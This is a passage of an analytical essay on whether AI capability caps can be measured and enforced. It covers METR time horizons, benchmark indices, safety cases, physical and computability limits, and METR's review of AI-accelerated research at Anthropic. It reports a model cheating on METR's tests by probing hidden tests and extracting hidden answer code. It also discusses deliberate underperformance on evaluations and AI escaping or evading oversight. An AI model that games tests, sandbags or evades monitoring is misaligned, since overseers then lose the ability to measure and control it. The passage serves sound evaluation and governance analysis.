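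The two approaches can support each other. Good locks and separate approvals raise the control threshold, because a system then needs more ability to escape. A cap keeps systems below that threshold, and it can be less exact when the threshold is higher. But companies earn money by giving AI agents broad access to email, code and payments, so commercial pressure works against both approaches.

### Limits that outsiders cannot check

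The software blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. The blogger accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume.

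The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic exempts safety research and decides what counts as safety research. Suppose a team uses a new model to write training examples that make its successor more honest, and the examples also make the successor better at mathematics. An outside evaluator who could see the work might be able to judge whether it broke the rule. The blogger complains that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check.

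OpenAI's perplexity scores have the same problem. InfoCom, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that third parties can't verify them because the test set is OpenAI's private code. Microsoft scored its own model on that code, but this doesn't confirm OpenAI's scores. Anthropic has published no such scores. Mowshowitz thinks one reason could be the restrictions on what the company may say until 14 December, following its stock-market listing.

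Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The disagreement is about whether his law would be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply of 2 December, Mowshowitz supports risk reports and audits but worries that companies could follow the wording of the rules and ignore their purpose. He also says that evaluators inside the companies are not getting the full access employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

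Tech Trenches contrasts Amodei's essay with a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under that bill, a court could have stopped a model only at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have had to show an imminent danger of losses above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people. Such a risk could be almost impossible to prove for a model still in training. Under the essay's pacing rules, a regulator would have to show only that the model had passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. A developer that wanted to keep training would then benefit from any test that made its model look weaker than it was.

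## Whether tests can measure capability and show its limit

A developer can make a model look weaker than it is, without falsifying anything, by testing it with a poor harness or too little computing time. A regulator who enforces a cap therefore needs both a scale for stating the limit and reason to believe that a model can't do much better than its score. Researchers have made more progress on scales than on the second requirement.

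### A single number for every possible task

The most general scale so far is purely mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed expert definitions of human intelligence into a single idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*. The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, which the definition caps at 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024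 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor and prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, Legg and Hutter would need another way to weight the environments, since there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally.

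IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower on this scale than a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards. Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly in almost all others, while the basic program learns simple regularities in most environments.

An imaginary agent called AIXI has the highest possible score on the scale. AIXI considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, nor can anyone calculate another agent's exact score, since no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical substitute, but acknowledged that getting from the definition to a test "is not straightforward".

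Another problem is that *K*, the length of the shortest program, depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. Similarly, a recipe can be shorter if the cook already knows how to make a white sauce. Switching from one machine to another changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be much larger than ten, and a change of just ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold.

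Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They gave 99.9% of the total weight to an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. By choosing which action brings the reward, they can make an AIXI designed for a different machine score near the bottom. They also proved that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine under which it scores near the top.

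Leike and Hutter say that these machines are contrived. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent systems, and they may be right. But researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural. One could require that programs translate easily to and from a standard machine, but the choice of standard would still be arbitrary.

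The maximum score is also a poor guide to how powerful a system could become. Most of the weight is on simple environments, where a good agent soon has little left to gain. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^−1000, so a system could become far better at a complex task such as running a company with almost no change in its score.

Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary programs can come as close to the maximum as anyone likes. One such program is a table of what AIXI would do in each situation over a long enough period. The table exists mathematically, but nobody could compile it. It is an extreme example of a possible system that no series of improvements would reach.

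The computer scientist Hector Zenil and colleagues built a test called SuperARC on the same theory, intending it to cover everything from narrow programs to superintelligence. The test gives a model sequences to continue, or asks it to find short programs that generate them. Evaluators can produce new sequences on demand, which makes memorised answers less useful. Evaluators can't compute the shortest possible program, so they have to approximate it. A high score would show skill at finding hidden rules in data, but it would be weak evidence about a model's ability to persuade people or do laboratory work.

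### Task length, benchmarks and profiles

METR measures difficulty in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, takes an average of their successful times, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a logistic curve then predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

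*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

If an agent has a two-hour horizon and *β* is 1, it should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to take a person about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. For longer tasks, the curve falls to 1% at 198 hours and never reaches zero, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can't do a two-day task.

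The horizon measures only how difficult the tasks are, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

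The time a task takes people has so far been a good predictor of whether a model can do it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the models of early 2025 succeeded at almost every task that took people less than four minutes and at fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. However, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and automatic marking, and the people who set the reference times had no more background than a new employee. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR expects the length of task they can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

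The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A statistical model estimates from these scores both how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. AI models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared, much as chess ratings allow a comparison between players who have never met. On this index GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The units are a convention, so a score of 167 does not mean 11% more capability than a score of 150.

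A model's index score can also change without any change to the model. Epoch put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its index and at 142.7 in a later one. The difference is trivial, but a law that set a cap at 160 would have to specify which edition of the index applies.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by fixing the scales in advance. They wrote instructions for rating any question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and the ability to model other people's beliefs. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

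A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. Ability is meant to be a property of the model, so unlike the percentage of correct answers, it shouldn't depend on the mixture of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3.

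*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, uses this distinction to explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a harder one.

The profiles also help to predict success on individual questions. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the demand on the second scale exceeds its ability, even though it has ability to spare on the third. Microsoft describes these predictions as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to refer to a different statistic in the paper, the probability that the method predicts a higher chance of success for a question GPT-4o got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. The average over all 15 models was 84%, and it fell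 to 75% for questions from entirely new benchmarks.

### Whether one number is enough

Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single IQ score is informative. This pattern need not hold for AI models. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improves its logic, mathematics and social understanding. A small reasoning model can therefore beat a large ordinary one at logic but lose to it on medical facts. Which of the two is more capable depends on how much weight each subject gets.

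Tasks that take people the same time can differ in similar ways. One may take a day because it requires a difficult idea, and another because it involves a lot of routine work. Zhou and colleagues separate these by measuring the time a question takes on its own scale, called volume. Ten easy additions take longer than one and offer more chances for mistakes, but they don't require better arithmetic. METR partly addresses the problem by excluding tasks that people could simply split up. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task.

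Another way to divide up intelligence is to use statistics to find groups of tests on which models' scores rise and fall together. The groups depend on which models are in the sample, and Zhou and colleagues note that two such studies a few months apart got different results. The *ADELE technical blog* instead defends choosing a moderate number of basic abilities beforehand, on the assumption that all cognitive tasks draw on them. This lets researchers compare profiles over time, but they can overlook an ability when choosing the set. The 18 scales come largely from research on humans and animals, and the first version covers only text.

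A single index can still show that progress has sped up, or that one company is about a year ahead of another. But if the control threshold is a profile of abilities, two models with an index of 160 could be on opposite sides of it. A cap would have to name the abilities that matter, and somebody would have to show that a given model lacks them.

### What a failure proves

Reliable success at a task shows that a system can do it, but failure may only reflect a poor prompt or harness. Even with the best possible set-up, a system may fail a set of trials by chance, which limits what those failures can rule out.

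Suppose a model attempts a task 50 times and always fails. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the evaluator can rule out only success rates above roughly 6%. At a 6% success rate, 10,000 attempts by users would produce about 600 successes.

METR normally runs each task six times. Even if a model fails all six, its success rate could be as high as 39%. METR can still estimate a horizon because it combines the results of many tasks, but it can't infer from six runs that a model is incapable of a particular task. To rule out success rates above one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 failures in a row, which is feasible for a short quiz question but hardly for a task that takes an agent several hours.

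How much a small success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. A burglar who sets off the alarm on 94% of attempts will soon be caught, but someone running a program in private can keep retrying until it works.

The calculation also assumes that later attempts will resemble the ones in the test. Fifty attempts with the same harness are good evidence about that harness. Ordinary users might do worse than the evaluator, but a determined one will keep trying different tools and prompts and remember what worked. Repeating the test with the same harness, however many times, doesn't measure what such a user could achieve.

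Evaluators therefore work on elicitation before they score a model. METR first runs a new model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a harness, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the main set of tasks and checks that the model had enough computing budget. This removes many false failures, but METR can't know how much better the model would perform with a harness that nobody has written yet.

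### The same model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that effect can be. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long game. The foundation published both results on the same day in September.

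The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, because every model gets the same harness. The higher figure matters more for an upper estimate, because it shows what Astra can do when well equipped. An evaluator who had only the standard harness might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond Astra. Astra's result with the other harness showed that this was wrong, without any further training, although one could also say that the system tested was slightly different.

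A test on which a model scores 99.9% also can't show how much more the model can do, and time horizons have reached a similar point. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, METR (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

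When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the data give little evidence of where its success rate starts to fall as tasks get longer. "At least 16 hours" is therefore only a lower limit. The horizon might be 20 hours or 200, and METR would need longer tasks to find out. A skilled person would have to spend several days on each one just to set the reference time.

The general scales have no top level, but the supply of hard questions is limited. Zhou and colleagues had few questions at level 5, and the best models still answered a good share of them correctly. To draw the rest of each curve, they added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight, so ability scores above 5 depend partly on that assumption. Harder questions would help, but someone would have to judge how demanding a question is before any person or model can answer it.

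### When a model cheats

METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

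| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the runs left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

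Discarding runs in which the model cheats fits Harding and Sharadin's account of capability best, because a model that steals the answer hasn't attempted the task. The standard rule counts these runs as failures, which may make the model look too weak. Under a cap on time horizons, the rule could even reward cheating, because a model that cheated more would appear safer. Cheating also requires ability, and finding a flaw in the test software may be better evidence of a model's chances of escaping control than finishing the assigned program.

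METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to estimate an upper limit when the main test fails, but a trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, which is when the estimate would matter most. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

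Beyond all these difficulties, a model may underperform on purpose, and then even a well-designed test gives a figure that is too low.

### Arguing that a system is incapable

Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and they often argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. A safety case is a builder's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The method is familiar from nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a widely available model. Its central claim is that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and the supporting evidence shows that the system has not crossed certain red lines in capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops this kind of argument, called an inability argument, for cyberattacks.

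*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what such an argument has to establish. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a bank's payment system. A "red team" of specialists playing the attacker would proceed as follows:

1. They list the strategies by which the model, or someone using it, could do this if there were no restrictions.
2. They design harmless proxy tasks, such as attacking a practice network, that any system able to carry out one of the strategies could complete.
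3. They show that the model fails these tasks even after further training on them, and that such training reliably brings out the relevant ability.

The developer also has to assume that the specialists are about as good at finding strategies as the users and the model are, and that the model will stay incapable even as it learns or people modify it during use.

The proxy tasks make the argument practical because they can be much easier than the real task. A pool test is enough to show that someone who can't swim one length can't swim the English Channel. The argument is therefore strongest for models far below the danger level. If a model completes the easy proxies, the developer has to use harder ones that are closer to the real task, and the model's failure on those leaves a smaller margin for error.

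The assumption about the red team gets weaker as models improve. Specialists can probably think of most of the strategies available to a system less skilled than they are. If the system is much better than they are at finding strategies, they may miss its best one, and failure at every proxy task is then only weak evidence of inability. Further training has a similar weakness because it often uses human demonstrations, and people cannot demonstrate a skill that no person has. Inability arguments therefore work best for systems well below the best humans, but OpenAI's proposed cap is for systems well above them.

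The conclusion also lasts only as long as the assumption about later changes holds. METR stated its version of this assumption when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It had previously judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves beyond human control. METR estimated the new model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It found no critical changes in the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives, and so considered the new model a low-risk step. A large change in any of these would have undermined the earlier judgement even if the time horizon had stayed the same.

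A numerical margin can make this kind of assumption easier to check. Suppose the danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours, and tests estimate a model's horizon at 10 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 20. If new tools and harnesses doubled the horizon of the same weights every four months, the model would reach the danger level in eight months by the central estimate, but in four by the upper limit. A cautious developer would therefore repeat the tests within four months. METR's standard rule gives an upper limit of 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would leave no margin below this invented threshold.

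METR thinks that current models' limited capability does more than their alignment to reduce the risk that they cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. If METR is right, much of today's safety depends on models being unable to cause such a loss. Most of the evidence that they are unable comes from tests of one agent at a time, which miss anything that only a group of agents could do.

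A company that runs a model on its own servers can repeat the tests when a better harness appears, and withdraw the model if it scores too high. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, so its inability argument has to cover every tool, harness and round of further training that anyone adds for as long as copies exist.

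## Which barriers are fixed and which can move

Physics sets fixed limits on computing speed and on prediction, and mathematics sets one on what a program can find out about other programs. Sceptics such as Thorstad rely on scarce ideas, slow experiments and a shortage of chips, which are barriers that research or money might move. An argument that a published model cannot do something has to cover tools that nobody has built yet, and a fixed limit applies whatever tools are built.

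### How much a kilogram can compute

In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the speed of the fastest possible computer. A computer works by changing from one physical state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how often anything can do that. The maximum number of changes per second is

4*E*/*h*

where *E* is the available energy and *h* is Planck's constant, a very small number. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. A one-kilogram computer therefore can't do more than about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

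A data centre with a million AI chips does about 10²¹ operations per second if each chip manages 10¹⁵. If testing one key takes a million operations, the data centre would need about ten million billion years to try every possible key to a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, while Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need less than a millionth of a second.

Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's computer. It would have to turn all its mass into energy and keep computing at several hundred million degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

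Heat sets a limit much closer to present engineering. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*·*T*·ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, count this rule, known as Landauer's limit, among the physical caps on AI progress. If the data centre above draws a gigawatt and each operation erases 10,000 bits, it could run about 35,000 times as fast as it does now before reaching the limit, which is roughly 15 doublings. Building a second data centre would also add computing power. In theory, a computer that could run its steps backwards could avoid most of this heat, because it would erase almost nothing.

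Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Researchers combine algorithms and hardware in a measure called "effective compute", in which halving the computing a task needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. Even if their estimate is ten orders of magnitude too high, effective compute could still grow at least ten-billion-fold.

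A ten-billion-fold increase in computing may not increase ability nearly as much. If every tenfold increase brought one equal step in ability, as in Thorstad's chess example, 20 orders of magnitude would bring 20 steps. In predicting text, where no model can get below a certain error, later tenfold increases might bring almost no improvement. So physics probably allows enough computing for a system to pass the control threshold, but it's unclear from this whether more computing is what such a system would need.

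### Twelve bounces

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes things that even a system with unlimited computing and memory would do badly. These involve chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially with time.

Their main example is a simplified game of pinball, which their research group, AI Impacts, works through in detail. Three identical disks stand at the corners of a triangle, and a ball bounces between them without friction. The player launches the ball and tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

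Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *δ* apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at points where its surface faces slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least *δ*/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the disk. The bounce doubles this, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*δ*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

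2*L* × *δ*/*R*

With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, the distance between the two paths grows to five times the original, and the next bounce multiplies it by five again. A player who knows the ball's position only to within *δ* can't tell which of the two paths it is on.

If the player places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty exceeds the radius of a disk at the fourth bounce. If the player places it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, this happens at the twelfth bounce. Each further thousandfold gain in precision would add only about four bounces.

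AI Impacts concludes that nobody can predict more than 12 bounces even in principle. It cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more precisely a ball's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes. But for a real pinball, which weighs 80 grams, that principle alone would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. The jitter of the atoms in the ball and the disks limits prediction before the uncertainty principle does. The correction barely helps the player anyway, since a ten-million-fold gain in precision adds only ten bounces.

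A superintelligence with better cameras might predict eight bounces where a person can predict three or four, but it would have no advantage in predicting the thirtieth. Heninger and Johnson add that one can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some systems even the statistics change unpredictably, so less can be forecast.

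This ceiling matters less when a planner doesn't have to predict the unpredictable part of a system. Professional pinball players, for example, mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. As AI Impacts explains, they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

A planner can also correct errors as it goes. If the player could measure the ball after each bounce and nudge it back on course, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow only to half a millimetre before being corrected. The player would need to predict only one bounce at a time and could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely. Engineers balance rockets on their exhaust in the same way, though no one could calculate the whole flight in advance.

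For an AI trying to escape control, the important unpredictability would be in human behaviour. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. They think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. But they say nobody yet knows how far chaos in neurons affects the behaviour of the whole brain.

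Many attacks require knowing only how often people do something, not which people will do it. Suppose 3% of employees open a malicious attachment, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. If 200 employees get the message and decide independently, the chance that at least one opens it is over 99%. Chaos can much more easily disrupt a plan that depends on one particular guard opening one particular door. The people trying to stop an AI face the same unpredictability, so it doesn't consistently favour either side.

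Chaos also affects one of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI, that we could build it by simulating a brain. Heninger and Johnson argue that a simulated neuron may need far more detail if real neurons amplify microscopic differences, so copying a brain could be much harder than people assume. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a copy that behaves exactly as the original would have. But a copy that soon behaved differently might be just as intelligent, and most AI developers aren't copying brains.

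People live in the same chaotic world as machines, and they still build bridges and win wars. A sceptic who argues from chaos therefore has to show that people have already found nearly all of the world's useful regularities, and the pinball calculation doesn't show this.

### What no program can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, somebody could write another that runs it to predict whether the new program will stop, and then does the opposite.

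In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to argue that perfect oversight is impossible. Suppose an overseer had a checker that could always correctly determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Someone could take a harmless program that may or may not stop, such as a search for a number with some rare property, and build a larger program that runs the search first and does something harmful if the search stops.

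The larger program does harm only if the search stops, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether it does. Because the same construction works for every other harmless program, a perfect checker could tell whether any of them stops. Turing proved that no program can do this, so a perfect checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

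The theorem applies to a checker that must be right about every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, such as that a program that only adds two numbers will stop. An overseer can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it declares safe. Such a checker rejects some harmless programs, as compilers often do, so its users lose some useful ones.

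Developers can also choose designs that are easy to check. If a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program in it stops. A language model also computes its next token in a fixed number of steps, so that computation always stops. Whether the system ever stops becomes an open question only when a harness lets the model run repeatedly and store its results.

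Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so an observer could in principle run it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is infeasible in practice, since 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Large AI systems are hard to check mostly because of their size and because nobody can write down exactly what counts as harm.

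The ceiling also limits the AI. A system building a successor can't have a general method for deciding whether a given program will pursue the same goals, nor can it predict in every case what a monitoring program will do. It can get around this the way its overseers do, by choosing a successor it can check. An AI trying to hide something would write programs that are hard to judge, but an overseer who rejects every program they can't judge would reject those too. That policy is vulnerable to commercial pressure, because a company loses money on every useful program it rejects.

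People can't solve Turing's problem either, so the theorem says little about how far machines could surpass them.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

Fixed ceilings guarantee that growth in capability stops somewhere, but they seem far too high to decide how fast it goes before then. Jafari and colleagues study the speed with a simple law:

d*I*/d*t* = *a* × *I*^*p*

*I* is capability, *a* is a constant, and *p* describes how strongly capability affects its own rate of growth. If doubling a system's capability doubles the speed at which it improves, *p* is 1. If the speed quadruples, *p* is 2, and if it rises by about 41%, *p* is 0.5.

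Jafari and colleagues prove that if *a* stays bounded, capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if *p* is greater than 1. In the table below, capability starts at 1 and *a* is 1. One unit of time is how long the system would take to double its capability if it kept improving at its initial speed.

| *p* | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
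| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | At time 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | Never |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 | Never |
| 0 | 9 | 99 | 999 | Never |

The last row is Benthall's case of growth at a constant speed. If the time unit is a year and the control threshold is at 100, society has one year to prepare in the first row, about four and a half in the second and 18 in the third. All four systems pass the threshold, although only one would reach infinity in a finite time.

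When *p* is close to 1, whether growth is finite or infinite has little effect on when a system reaches a given threshold, such as a capability of 100. With a *p* of 1.1, capability reaches 100 after about 3.7 units of time and infinity after 10. With a *p* of 0.9, it reaches 100 after about 5.8 units and never reaches infinity. A proof that *p* is below 1 would rule out an infinite explosion, but in this example the system would still reach the threshold only about two units later.

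Jafari and colleagues translate limits on electric power, cooling and memory into caps on how fast a system can improve, and show when such caps rule out a runaway, by which they mainly mean growth to infinity in a finite time. Most of their guarantees therefore do little to rule out a system crossing a finite threshold. Some of their controls are more useful here, because they would keep capability below a stated level by restricting power or computing speed, though only while somebody enforces the restrictions.

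They propose to estimate *p* from public or company data by measuring how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises. As with Chalmers's explosions, the result depends on the scale. On a scale that counts doublings, the steady exponential growth in the second row becomes growth at a constant speed, and *p* drops from 1 to 0.

*p* can also change. It can fall when a barrier takes effect, as in the earlier example where each generation brought fewer doublings than the last, and rise when researchers find a way round a barrier.

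### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In AI development, the movable barriers are mostly ideas, computing power, data and experiments. Models can ease a shortage of data by writing their own practice problems, at least where a program can check the answers. Experiments are harder to replace, because a researcher has to test a new training idea, which takes time on scarce chips.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at how well these barriers are holding. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment,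 though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it used to compare how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express reports that the later models include three unreleased ones whose training finished between July and October 2026. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try these models itself.

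The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. Other calculations give quite different figures:

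| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Toby Ord's reading of the same scores | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR says the figure may be lower with all developers' models included because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Luisa Rodriguez of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. An earlier essay, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested that progress might slow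 again for this reason once computing returned to its trend.

The newer unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, because the faster pace continued after Mythos. Ord's reading still leaves a speed-up of 40%. The researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but then outsiders can't judge the main reason.

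METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up today, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR is very uncertain about the 80%. Anthropic's staff don't agree on a figure, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

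In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and a twelvefold gain for individual employees is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose that 45% of a research project's time is spent waiting for training runs and other things that AI can't shorten. If the rest goes 12 times as fast, the whole project goes about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would only raise the speed-up to about 2.2 times, unless somebody also shortened the wait.

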